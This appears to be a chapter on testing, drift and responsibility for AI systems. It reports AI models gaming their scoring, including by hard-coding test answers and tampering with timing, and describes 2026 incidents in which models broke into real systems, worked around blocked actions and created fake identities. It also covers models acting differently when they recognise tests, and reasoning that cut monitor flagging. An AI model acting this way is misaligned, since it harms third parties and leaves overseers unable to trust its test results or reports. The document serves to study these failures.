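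Where no such check exists, the hospital or airline relies on evidence about the system rather than about the particular result. It can reasonably be held responsible for how well it tested the system, which results it sends to a person to review, and whether those tests still apply to the system it is using, but not for knowing that a particular diagnosis was right.

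## Goal-directedness and whether tests can be trusted

When nobody can check an AI system's individual answers, people rely on tests of the system. An ordinary software bug, such as a wrong sign in a formula, doesn't depend on which tests are run later. But a goal-directed system that has to pass a test may find an unintended way to pass it. Researchers call this *specification gaming*, which means satisfying instructions or a success criterion as written without doing what the people who wrote them wanted. When it happens during training, they often call it reward hacking.

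### A program that passes its tests

Suppose an airline refunds the full fare to customers who cancel at least 14 days ahead, half the fare for 7 to 13 days' notice, and nothing for less. The airline asks an AI coding agent to write a program that calculates refunds, and supplies three test cases. After failing several times, the agent writes a program that lists the three test cases with their correct answers and returns zero for everything else. The table compares this with a program in which a human programmer wrote "more than 14 days" instead of "at least 14 days".

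| Fare | Days' notice | In the tests? | Correct refund | Program with a bug | Program fitted to the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £200 | 20 | Yes | £200 | £200 | £200 |
| £300 | 10 | Yes | £150 | £150 | £150 |
| £120 | 2 | Yes | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| £400 | 14 | No | £400 | £200 | £0 |
| £250 | 30 | No | £250 | £250 | £0 |

Both programs pass. If the airline adds the fourth row to its tests, the programmer will find the bug, and the correction will work for every customer who gives 14 days' notice. The agent could instead add a fourth entry to its list, which would improve the score without improving the program.

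The airline can catch this by keeping some tests secret. If 30% of customers are owed nothing, the fitted program has a 30% chance of passing one randomly chosen secret test, but only about six chances in a million of passing ten. Secret tests work less well when the shortcut doesn't affect the output. An agent told to fix a database without interrupting service might shut it down, make the repair and restart it, and a test that checked only the finished database would not detect the interruption.

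Training can encourage such shortcuts. In reinforcement learning, developers let a model attempt a task many times and adjust its weights to make high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. If the score is based on the number of tests passed, a list of the expected answers scores as high as a working program and may be easier to find.

A search process can game its test without producing something that has goals. The evolutionary search that Bostrom described exploited a gap in its criterion for success, but the circuit it produced only picked up a radio signal. An AI agent, by contrast, can search for a shortcut while doing a user's task, so the problem can reappear after developers finish testing.

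### How often models game their tasks

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 had gamed the scoring in 0.7% of its runs on one large set of software tasks and about 30% on a smaller set of research-engineering tasks. In the smaller set, the model could see the code that calculated its score. When asked to make a program faster, it sometimes tampered with the timing instead. METR asked o3 ten times whether such behaviour matched what the user wanted, and it answered no every time, so a misunderstanding of the request is unlikely to explain the behaviour.

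URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), an automated summary of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), reports that 16% of successes on hard tasks in early 2026 involved cheating. This is a share of successes rather than of all runs, so it can't be compared directly with the o3 figures. If the figure is right, an agent credited with 50 successes on hard tasks would have earned about 42 of them without cheating.

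In September 2026 Anthropic published figures from a language-model classifier it had run on training episodes. The classifier looked for episodes in which a model recognised a constraint, justified ignoring it and then broke it. For Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, it flagged 3.4% of episodes early in reinforcement learning and 2.0% late. In about 42% of the flagged episodes, or roughly 1% of all training episodes, the model reasoned that the tests would not check for the violation. These figures exclude any gaming in which the model never mentioned the constraint, and they depend on how well the classifier worked.

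These rates vary so much because the tasks differ. A model has more opportunity to look for a shortcut when it can see how it will be scored, and more reason to when it has no legitimate way to finish. We can learn little about those conditions from an average over thousands of easier tasks.

### The 2026 cybersecurity incidents

Anthropic's figures come from *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, its investigation of four cases in which Claude models entered real computer systems during tests. The tests, all built by one outside partner, were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to retrieve secret information from a target computer. The instructions described fictional targets and stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. None of the instructions specified which systems the models were allowed to access.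 As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products.

| Model | What it did | How its reasoning described the surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in a public software repository and entered a security company's database | Simulated |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated system after its own target shut down | A replica of the internet, until it recognised a real company's name and stopped |
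| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Entered the systems of a company with nearly the same name as the fictional target, and copied and altered user records | Real, but part of the exercise |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered an outside party's system after trying to abandon the task | Part of the exercise |

Anthropic found the first three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and the fourth among transcripts that this search had missed. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Seven is a small number out of so many runs, but it doesn't measure how often a model would misbehave if given the chance, because most runs did not combine an open connection with a task the model couldn't finish.

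Similar events happened at other companies. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had entered another company's systems during testing, which Meta confirmed. The Indian Express reported in September that Google had confirmed Gemini had done the same to three companies.

Anthropic's most detailed evidence comes from showing each result that Mythos 5 received during the incident to a fresh copy of the model, without the surrounding record. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly treated only about 1% as real, described 72% as part of a simulation, and ignored the question for the rest. For the internal research model, the shares treated as real were 66% out of context and 31% during the period when it was considering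 the question. Both models could recognise evidence that the systems were real, but they discounted much of it while pursuing the task.

The researchers also restarted Mythos 5 from points in the record after editing what it had just read. At one point, adding realistic details raised the share of runs in which its reasoning mentioned that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it continued stayed at around 45%. It abandoned its original route only when it was told outright that the machine was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of runs.

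Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that the exercise's organisers had arranged access. Extra evidence that the company was real barely changed the model's behaviour, but a notice forbidding access cut the rate at which it engaged the target from about 69% to 23%. A direct instruction from the operator cut the rate to zero. When the researchers asked who had authorised the attack, the model admitted every time that nobody had.

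Anthropic found no attempt in these four cases to conceal the actions, coordinate with other AI agents or pursue anything beyond the assigned exercise. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried eight times to give up, but the command for ending the task didn't work.

A separate case at the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, was worse in this respect. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the testers had deliberately allowed internet access, and in 9 of 43 runs Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise that affected real people or organisations. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the model also behaved dishonestly, including by creating fake identities. So the lack of concealment in the four earlier cases is not evidence that the model never deceives anyone.

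### A misconfigured tool or a reckless agent?

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, treated the first three cases mainly as operational failures. The models had apparently attacked real targets because they mistook them for simulated ones. By 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described both a failure of operational security and a problem with the models' alignment. In September, the company said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had said.

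The original reading still explains a good deal. Without the open connection, none of the four incidents would have happened. The instructions were false about the internet and did not specify which systems were out of bounds. Test equipment with a working command for abandoning an impossible task would also have helped. When the researchers gave the internal research model such a command and told it that using it would carry no penalty, the model stopped every time within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. An engineer would regard most of these problems as faults to repair, starting with the connection.

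A defender of the tool view could also point to the other safeguards. Anthropic tested the classifiers that screen requests to one of its released models and found they would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth.

But the misconfiguration doesn't explain why models behave so differently when they face the same obstacle. Anthropic built a simulated exercise that a model could solve only by going outside the permitted systems, and counted the runs in which the model did something severely harmful, such as breaking into a third party's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Sonnet 5 in 12%. An automated tester was trying to provoke misbehaviour, so these rates are probably higher than they would be in a fixed exercise, and the difference between models is more informative than any single rate.

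The agent reading explains this better. On that reading, the models are disposed, to different degrees, to continue a task when the ordinary routes are closed. This also fits Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5 often tried to find a way around when an automatic safeguard denied one of its actions, though the researchers saw only simple attempts. A script with a wrong server address might connect to a stranger's computer, but if someone blocked the connection, it would fail or repeat the same request.

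However, the word "agent" can suggest more consistency than the models showed. When the researchers reminded Mythos 5 to interact only with the systems named in its task, it stopped immediately in 90% of runs, but the figure fell to 40% if the model had taken three more turns after the reminder. A person who understood the order would usually either keep following it or ignore it from the start. Anthropic suspects a momentum effect, in which a model's own recent activity makes it more likely to continue. An overseer would be wrong to assume that one clear instruction is enough, or that the model has a fixed plan to disobey.

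The model's reasoning also made monitoring harder. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's statements that everything was simulated, compared with about half when it couldn't. A faulty thermometer doesn't produce explanations that might persuade an inspector to ignore the fault. Overseers of AI agents therefore need at least one check that judges the actions separately from the agent's explanation.

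The two readings therefore support different precautions, and a company needs both. The tool reading points to the easiest fix, which is to close the connection. On the agent reading, there is reason to expect trouble the next time a connection is left open by mistake, and reason to train models to stop when they can't complete a task legitimately.

### When a system can recognise a test

A test result carries over to later use only if, among other things, the system does not behave differently because someone is testing it. A system that can recognise a test may change its behaviour in response, even if every test case is otherwise realistic.

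Suppose a model recognises a proportion *r* of its tests and always behaves well in those. In *n* tests without a failure, only (1 − *r*)*n* could have revealed the problem. The rule of three then gives an upper bound on the failure rate in unrecognised cases of about

3 / ((1 − *r*)*n*).

If the model passes all 1,000 tests but recognises 90% of them as tests, only 100 are informative, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 0.3% to 3%. As *r*, the share of tests it recognises, approaches 1, the tests no longer give any useful upper bound. Testers rarely know *r*, and running more tests of the same recognisable kind doesn't help them estimate it.

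In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues showed language models transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for a human baseline and 50% for guessing. The researchers asked the models directly, so the result measures their ability to recognise tests, not how often they do so unprompted.

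In Anthropic's 2025 assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model remarked without prompting that it might be being tested in about 13% of transcripts from one set of automated audits. It may also have noticed in other transcripts without saying so. The researchers therefore also suppressed patterns of internal activity associated with being tested, and the model misbehaved more often under some of these interventions. This is better evidence than the remarks alone that recognising a test had influenced its behaviour, although suppressing the patterns may have disrupted other things too.

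In the 2026 incidents, the models made the opposite error. They mistook part of the real world for a test and behaved worse because of it. When Anthropic inserted a statement into the internal research model's reasoning that its surroundings were real, the model backed off in every run. It never backed off after a statement that they were simulated, and did so in 14% of runs after a neutral statement. In the later simulated exercises, every run with a severely harmful action included reasoning that the situation was fake in some way. In about a quarter of these runs, Mythos 5 accepted that the computers were real but described the people as bots or actors.

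This makes the simulated results hard to interpret. A model that correctly concludes it is in a simulation, and acts on that conclusion, might behave well with real customers, in which case the test has exaggerated the danger. But it might also mistake some real tasks for simulations. If it did so in 1% of real tasks and acted harmfully in 30% of those, it would do harm in 3,000 of every million real tasks. A developer would need to know how often the model makes this mistake in real use as well as how it behaves in the test.

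Mythos 5's answers also depended somewhat on who would supposedly read them. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers in the ordinary condition and in 27% when researchers described the answer as a private note that operators wouldn't see. The effect concerns what the model said rather than what it did, and Anthropic doesn't consider it large, but it still complicates the use of interviews in safety tests.

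Making tests more realistic should make a model less likely to recognize them, but testers also have to keep simulated dangers harmless, and a capable model may notice the signs of that. It would help to test the model on copies of real past tasks, monitor it in real use, and compare its behavior in the two settings. For these methods, testers only need to find out whether the features that distinguish tests from real use also change what the model does, not whether the model "knows" it is in a test.

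### Volkswagen's emissions software

Software doesn't need goals to recognise a test. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency found that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with a "defeat device", software that used sensor readings to detect an official emissions test. The software turned on pollution controls during a test and turned them off in ordinary driving, when emissions rose to up to 40 times the legal limit. The laboratory results were accurate, but only for how the cars behaved in the laboratory. Researchers at West Virginia University helped expose the difference by measuring emissions on the road.

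The defeat device breaks the same assumption as an AI model that behaves better during tests, so a failure of that assumption can't by itself establish the agent view. The software would have kept applying its rule even if Volkswagen had stopped caring about passing. If regulators had changed the test, engineers would have had to write a new method, because the software could not have invented one.

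Deborah Johnson, a philosopher of technology, and Mario Verdicchio, a computer scientist, use the case to separate two meanings of agency. The defeat device had *causal agency* because it helped bring about the fraud, while people had *intentional agency* because they meant to achieve something by it. Johnson and Verdicchio describe the fraud as the joint work of managers who wanted a car that met both performance and emissions targets, engineers who designed a way to seem to meet them, and the software that carried out that design. They call this combination "triadic agency" but assign responsibility only to the people.

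Managers blamed the engineers, who had allegedly added the device because they were afraid to report that the engines couldn't meet the standard. Johnson and Verdicchio reply that managers had set the targets and created a company in which employees feared admitting failure. Investigators could pursue the question of who was responsible because engineers had written the behaviour on purpose. They could look for the code and ask who had written and approved it.

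Johnson and Verdicchio then imagine that Volkswagen replaces its engineers with an advanced AI, tells it to pass the emissions test without making the car more expensive, and receives much the same software. This is specification gaming, because the software passes the test without serving the test's purpose, which is clean air. Johnson and Verdicchio would still look for the people responsible among the managers who delegated the task and the engineers who built the AI, and ask whether these people had considered that the AI might find an illegal solution and tried to rule it out. Like Bryson, they see no use in assigning responsibility to the AI.

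They also argue that a computational system has only causal agency, because human intentions differ in kind from computation. Defenders of the agent view would dispute this claim, but the conclusion about responsibility doesn't depend on it.

The Claude incidents differ from the real Volkswagen case because nobody wrote an instruction to treat the internet as a simulation, so investigators had no line of code to find and delete. Anthropic suggests training may have contributed, since many training tasks are simulated, but it could not identify a single root cause.

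They could still find a human decision that probably made the problem worse. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5. One version's training included some tasks that were impossible to complete legitimately, and rewarded the model for accepting failure. The company worried that these tasks made the model lazy. Employees found the version without them much more usable, and Anthropic released it although it did slightly worse on alignment tests. Anthropic now calls removing the tasks a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained on more of these tasks averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

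Volkswagen's engineers knew what their software would do because they had designed it to do that. Anthropic's staff knew they were accepting a small decline on some tests, and had seen milder forms of the behaviour in earlier models, but they did not choose the attacks. Carelessness is therefore an easier accusation to support against them than intent. The most useful records for an investigator may also be training decisions and test results, whereas in the Volkswagen case they were instructions in a program.

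### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

If a model may recognise its tests, a developer needs other grounds for thinking it safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. It drew on evidence about what the models could do, how they behaved and whether other safeguards would stop them. The report listed as a limitation the possibility that models recognise evaluations more often than Anthropic believes.

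In October METR published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's (2026) outside assessment of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of the safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

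The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages. Jurkovic and colleagues state that Anthropic removed nothing and that they didn't change their conclusions during Anthropic's review. The veto is a reason to be cautious about favourable findings, but these were only partly favourable.

Limited capability is a sensible reason to expect little harm from a model whose aims are uncertain. A model that can't carry out a long, complicated attack won't succeed at one, whatever its aims. If the model can tell when it is being tested, that weakens this argument less than it weakens a record of good behaviour, because a model can't demonstrate an ability it lacks. But it could perform below its ability, so Anthropic's report has to argue separately that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden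 capabilities.

The argument also stops holding as models improve. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

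## Adaptivity, unforeseen behaviour and moral responsibility

METR's conclusions applied to the models Anthropic had in July 2026. Like any test result, they become less informative once the system changes. If the spring in a kitchen scale weakens, the owner can recalibrate the scale with a known weight, and someone who dislikes a new version of an ordinary program can often go back to the previous one.

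An AI system can change after testing in at least four ways. Its developers can retrain it, its provider can alter the service without telling anyone, it can store memories, and it can respond to instructions or data it encounters during use. Recalibration and version numbers help with some of these changes much more than with others.

### Retraining

Firms often *fine-tune* a general model, which means training it further on examples of their own work. Fine-tuning adjusts parameters that the model also uses for other tasks, so side effects can appear in any of them, whereas a weak spring in a scale affects only its weight readings. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, cites an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a model to write insecure computer code, and its answers to unrelated questions began to include the claim that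 AI should enslave humanity.

Kaplan tried to supply something like the reference weights used to calibrate a scale. Kaplan first compared two samples of answers from the same model, which should show no difference, then fine-tuned two small models on medical advice, varying the share of subtly harmful advice from none to all. Llama 3.1 8B, which answers directly, behaved worse as the harmful share rose. Qwen3.5-9B, which reasons before it answers, seemed unaffected even when three quarters of the advice was harmful, and changed clearly only at 90%. But with its reasoning switched off, it got steadily worse as the share rose.

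A hospital that tested such a model with reasoning on, then turned reasoning off to save money, would be relying on a test of a different system. Kaplan caused the drift deliberately in small models, so the experiment doesn't show how often it happens in commercial ones. It does show that one reference check is not enough, because the change was concentrated in a few kinds of behaviour and even an average over all Kaplan's questions would have missed it.

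Developers can give a retrained model a new version number and keep the old weights. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is an early and much-discussed comparison of two such versions. It tested whether the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 could tell if each of 1,000 numbers was prime, and accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. Half of the numbers were prime, so always answering "not prime" would have scored 50%, and the June version gave that answer about 99% of the time.

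The instructions asked for step-by-step reasoning, which the March version usually supplied and the June version left out. Without that instruction, accuracy fell only from 59.6% to 51.0%, so about three quarters of the original drop came from the June version no longer benefiting from the instruction. GPT-3.5 improved on the same questions, from 49.6% to 76.2%. The results are a poor guide to whether the models had become less capable overall, and both models are long obsolete. The results do show how an update could break a program built around the old behaviour. However, both versions were dated and available at the same time, so a careful user could have compared them before switching.

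### Silent updates

A provider can also change a service without renaming it or announcing the change. It might replace the model, edit the hidden instructions that accompany each request, or send some requests to a cheaper model. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined the public documentation of nine AI providers. All nine offered some form of version identifier, but only two published a list of which version each general name currently referred to. None gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering their requests was the one described in its safety report. DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for ten documented releases in nineteen months.

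These scores measure disclosure, and one person assigned them, though a co-author audited the evidence. To estimate how often services actually change, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*) sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 *endpoints*, the addresses through which programs reach a particular model. They recorded the probabilities the model gave to possible next words. These probabilities fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, so the group looked for large, lasting shifts. Over more than four months, it found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. If changes occurred at random at that rate, an endpoint would have a 58% chance of changing at least once in a year (1 − e^−0.86).

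The rate varied a great deal between providers, and the group found no changes on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. It had monitored those for a combined 6.9 years, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/6.9, or about 0.43 changes per endpoint per year. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or show whether the answers got better or worse.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, extended the approach to services that don't reveal their probabilities. They searched for inputs for which the model rates two possible first words almost equally likely, because even a tiny change to the model can then switch which one it outputs. Over 23 days, 8 of 53 endpoints changed persistently. In one case, the host had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model and disclosed this in its public changelog.

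Measurements of behaviour are rarer. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk et al., 2026) used 14 conversations in which a simulated user expressed delusional or conspiratorial ideas. In August 2025, a version of GPT-5 available to outside programs showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery and encouragement of delusions, as helpful behaviour. In October, the model offered under the same name showed roughly the reverse ratio. The August figures came from an earlier project by one member of the group, Sam Paech, but an older model scored about the same both times, so a difference in method is a less likely explanation. Although the change was an improvement, anyone relying on the August results in October would have been wrong about the system.

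### OpenAI's withdrawn update

Testing each new version before release is the obvious safeguard. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the April 2025 update to GPT-4o passed the company's tests. OpenAI withdrew the update because it made the model noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning that the model told users what they wanted to hear. It endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

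The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. Before release, its automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead.

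The user trial was unlikely to reveal the fault because people often like flattery, and their approval influenced both the training and the decision to release. Recalibration would not have helped either, because OpenAI had no reference standard for sycophancy. It helped that OpenAI had kept the earlier model. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April, began withdrawing it on 28 April, and took about a day to restore the old version.

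### Memory and context

Stored memory can change a system's behaviour for one user without changing it for others, so two customers using the same version of a chatbot may get different advice. A tester who uses a new account tests the chatbot only with an empty memory. Clearing a customer's memory restores that condition, much as recalibration restores an instrument, but it also removes what the customer found useful.

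There is little evidence about how much this matters. OpenAI reported that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but said it had no evidence of a general effect. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that memory contributes to the reinforcement of delusions, but they could not test this because they used temporary chats.

Behaviour can also change within a single conversation. In the chat interface, Kirgis and colleagues found that ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 suggested outside help about equally often on average. ChatGPT-4o did so most around the fourth turn and less afterwards, while ChatGPT-5 did so less at first and most near the end, when a user whose delusions were growing might need help more.

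The model's weights stay fixed throughout a conversation, and only the input changes. But a tester who tried only single questions has no evidence of how the system will behave on the twentieth turn. Testers can get that evidence from long conversations, including ones in which the system reads documents and instructions from strangers. Starting a new conversation will usually undo a change in behaviour, provided the system hasn't saved anything.

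### Approving changes in advance

Medical regulators have partly addressed retraining. In the United States, the maker of an AI device can submit a *predetermined change control plan* with its application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, explain how the maker will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their likely effects. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application for each.

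*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, a model that helps doctors diagnose a disease that scars the lungs. Its makers retrained it under an authorised plan. The new version had to meet the original targets for detecting the disease and for correctly clearing patients without it. No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets, and the makers had to compare the old and new versions on subgroups of patients.

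Fibresolve was a "locked" device, so it did not learn from each patient it was used on. The plan allowed its makers to replace one fixed version with another, as in an ordinary software update, except that a regulator had agreed the test beforehand. Such a plan would work less well for a device that altered itself between tests. It also depends on choosing the right tests. If OpenAI had needed approval under a plan that listed only its existing evaluations, the April update would probably have passed.

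Few devices have such plans. RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* reports that 43 of 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 had one (5.4%). The consultancy Innolitics' *2025 Year in Review* counts 30 of 295 devices cleared in 2025 (about 10%), and its *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026) found references to plans in 12 of 86 authorisations (about 14%). The share may be rising, but this is uncertain because the counts used different methods. A device without a plan is still regulated, but its maker may have to apply again before changing it significantly.

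### The responsibility gap

If a system changes in ways its makers did not foresee and then harms someone, it may seem unfair to blame them. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) develops this thought into an argument:

1. People deserve blame for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened.
2. An ordinary machine comes with a description of what it will do. Operators answer for the results when it works as described, and the maker answers when it doesn't.
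3. A machine that keeps learning in use changes its own rules in response to what it meets, so its maker can neither predict nor control what it later does.
4. Operators often can't supervise it either, because it works too fast or has information they lack.
5. Some of the harm it does will therefore be harm for which nobody can justly be blamed.

Matthias's examples include a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs the company a great deal of money. The maker can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since installation. Such lifts learn by trial and error, so they must sometimes make mistakes to improve. Matthias doubts that society will give up learning machines, because fixed programs can't do some of the work it needs done, and concludes that morality and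 law will have to deal with the responsibility gap.

He treats moral and legal responsibility mostly together, but the law can make a company pay for harm without finding it blameworthy. The argument also fits some changes better than others. A provider chooses to retrain or silently update a system, and can test the result before anyone uses it. Memory and context are closer to the lift, because what the system stores or reads depends on people the maker has never met.

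The philosopher Robert Sparrow made a related argument about weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Neither its programmers nor the officer who sent it chose that target, and the programmers may have warned the army that it could attack the wrong ones. Punishing the machine would be pointless, because it can't suffer. Sparrow believed that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, so he concluded that using such weapons would be wrong. Matthias, by contrast, expected people to keep using learning machines and wanted new rules for them.

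Armies already hold officers responsible for firing shells that may land off target. Sparrow thought holding officers responsible would become unfair once a weapon chose its own targets. But the officer still decides where and when to send the weapon, and sending it where soldiers are likely to surrender could be reckless even if nobody can predict whom it will attack.

### Blame without exact foresight

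The same reply applies to the lift. Matthias admits in a footnote that its maker might be responsible for selling it without proper warnings, but he calls this a different point and adds that there may have been no safe alternative. The two points are harder to separate than he suggests. The maker couldn't know what the lift would learn, but it could easily foresee that somebody might wait too long. A fixed rule sending a lift to anyone who had waited five minutes would have got the executive to the meeting. If the maker had taken every reasonable precaution and the lift had still failed, that would be bad luck. Matthias accepts that nobody is to blame when a technician loses a remote-controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm.

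Matthias also rejects statistical foresight. Knowing that 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, he says, does not guarantee that a particular lift will avoid error. That is true, but a maker that installs 1,000 lifts can expect about 30 to perform worse than that, and can prepare for those failures without knowing which lifts will be affected. Similarly, drunk drivers deserve blame for hitting a pedestrian even though they couldn't have predicted which one.

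Dog owners are in a similar position. A dog keeps learning after its owner brings it home, and the owner can be at fault for letting it run loose even if they didn't foresee a particular bite. But people know roughly what dogs do, and the person holding the lead can usually restrain the dog. An airline that uses another company's chatbot has less control, because that company can change the chatbot's behaviour overnight.

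Some philosophers start instead with the duties people have before anything goes wrong. Dina Babushkina imagines someone deciding whether to adopt an animal they can't see, based only on an AI system's estimate of how likely it is to be a dog. The system has a high reported success rate but, like the husky program that Durán cites, it relies on snow in the background. Babushkina argues that before acting on the output, responsible people must ask what reason they have to believe it. She denies that using AI exempts anyone from responsibility, except in cases such as deliberate deception. These duties don't require anyone to predict a particular error, so a device maker that skips the tests in its change plan has done wrong whatever fault the tests would have found.

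Programmers don't foresee ordinary bugs either, which is perhaps the biggest problem for Matthias's argument. He says that people can always identify, isolate and fix the errors in conventional programs, and that programmers are rightly held responsible for them. The first claim is too strong, since the researchers who accidentally scrambled their statin patients' identifiers never understood how it had happened.

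Bugs at Anthropic are a better test of the second claim. According to Chauvin and colleagues, infrastructure faults in 2025 made Claude's answers worse for weeks before anyone detected them, and at the peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. The faults included routing errors that sent requests to misconfigured servers. The engineers presumably didn't foresee these errors, or they would have prevented them. But they could foresee that some requests might go to the wrong place, a familiar problem in large services, and they could compare answers from different servers.

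When deciding whether people deserve blame for an error, it makes more sense to ask whether they could have foreseen that kind of error and had a reasonable way to catch it than whether they could have foreseen the exact error. If blame required foresight of the exact error, hardly anyone would deserve blame for a bug, and Matthias can't accept that because he thinks programmers do. By the broader standard, OpenAI deserves some blame for its April update, which it described as "the wrong call". Some testers were uneasy, and staff had already discussed the risk of sycophancy, but nobody had built a release test for it.

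An engineer can still find a routing error by reading the rule that sends requests to servers, even if nobody has made that mistake before. Nobody can read a model's weights in that way, so developers usually have to suspect a fault before they can test for it. Companies that trained models on insecure code had little reason to check whether this changed the models' answers to unrelated questions until researchers reported that it could, but now they have good reason to check. The gap in blame is therefore real but narrower than Matthias thought, and it shrinks as people learn how these systems fail. It could widen again if new kinds of failure appear in new models faster than researchers can discover them.

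Silent updates make blame harder to assign in practice. If a provider changes a model overnight and an airline's chatbot starts giving bad advice, the airline may not have been able to control or foresee this. The provider had control and knew it had made a change, so much of the blame should shift to it. But the airline would first have to show that the model had changed, and Abraham and Bucknall found no provider whose public information would let the airline verify which model it had been using.

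## How the law assigns responsibility

An airline that blames its chatbot's bad advice on an unannounced update needs evidence that only the provider has. Its case may therefore depend more on who has to prove what than on who was careless. Criminal courts in England face the same difficulty when a prosecution relies on a computer's output, and they start by assuming that the computer worked.

### The presumption that computers work

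English courts presume that "mechanical instruments" were working properly at the relevant time unless someone produces evidence that they weren't. In a 1964 case about a collision at a junction, the Court of Appeal presumed that the traffic lights had been working. The legal commentator David Allen Green explains that courts need such starting points to keep cases manageable, just as they assume a contract is genuine until someone shows it is a forgery. In his view, a presumption causes injustice when it is unrealistic or when the other side has no realistic way to rebut it.

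In 1984 Parliament took a stricter line on computers, and section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act required prosecutors to prove that a computer was operating properly before a court could admit a document it had produced. Judges did not always ask for much proof. In 1993 the House of Lords accepted a store detective's word that a shop's computerised tills were working. In 1997 it accepted the reading from a breath-testing machine whose clock was more than an hour wrong, because the clock had no effect on the measurement of alcohol. That was sensible for an instrument whose parts do separate jobs. Much less convincingly, Lord Hoffmann, one of the judges, added that nobody needs expertise in electronics to know whether a computer is working properly.

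That same year, the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing section 69. According to the Law Gazette, the Post Office had wanted this change. Parliament repealed the section in a 1999 Act, and the old presumption about "mechanical instruments" returned. The Commission took that term to include computers.

The Commission did see the danger, and asked how a defendant could produce evidence of a fault "without any knowledge of the working of the machine" (quoted in Bohm, Christie and colleagues, 2022, *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly*). It expected courts to demand very little from such a defendant. Once the defendant had raised a real doubt, the prosecution would have to prove to the usual criminal standard that the computer was reliable.

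### The Post Office prosecutions

In 1999 the Post Office began introducing Horizon, a computer system that kept its branches' accounts. When Horizon showed a cash shortfall at a branch, the Post Office often treated it as theft or false accounting by the subpostmaster who ran the branch. Courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters between 1999 and 2015 on evidence from the system.

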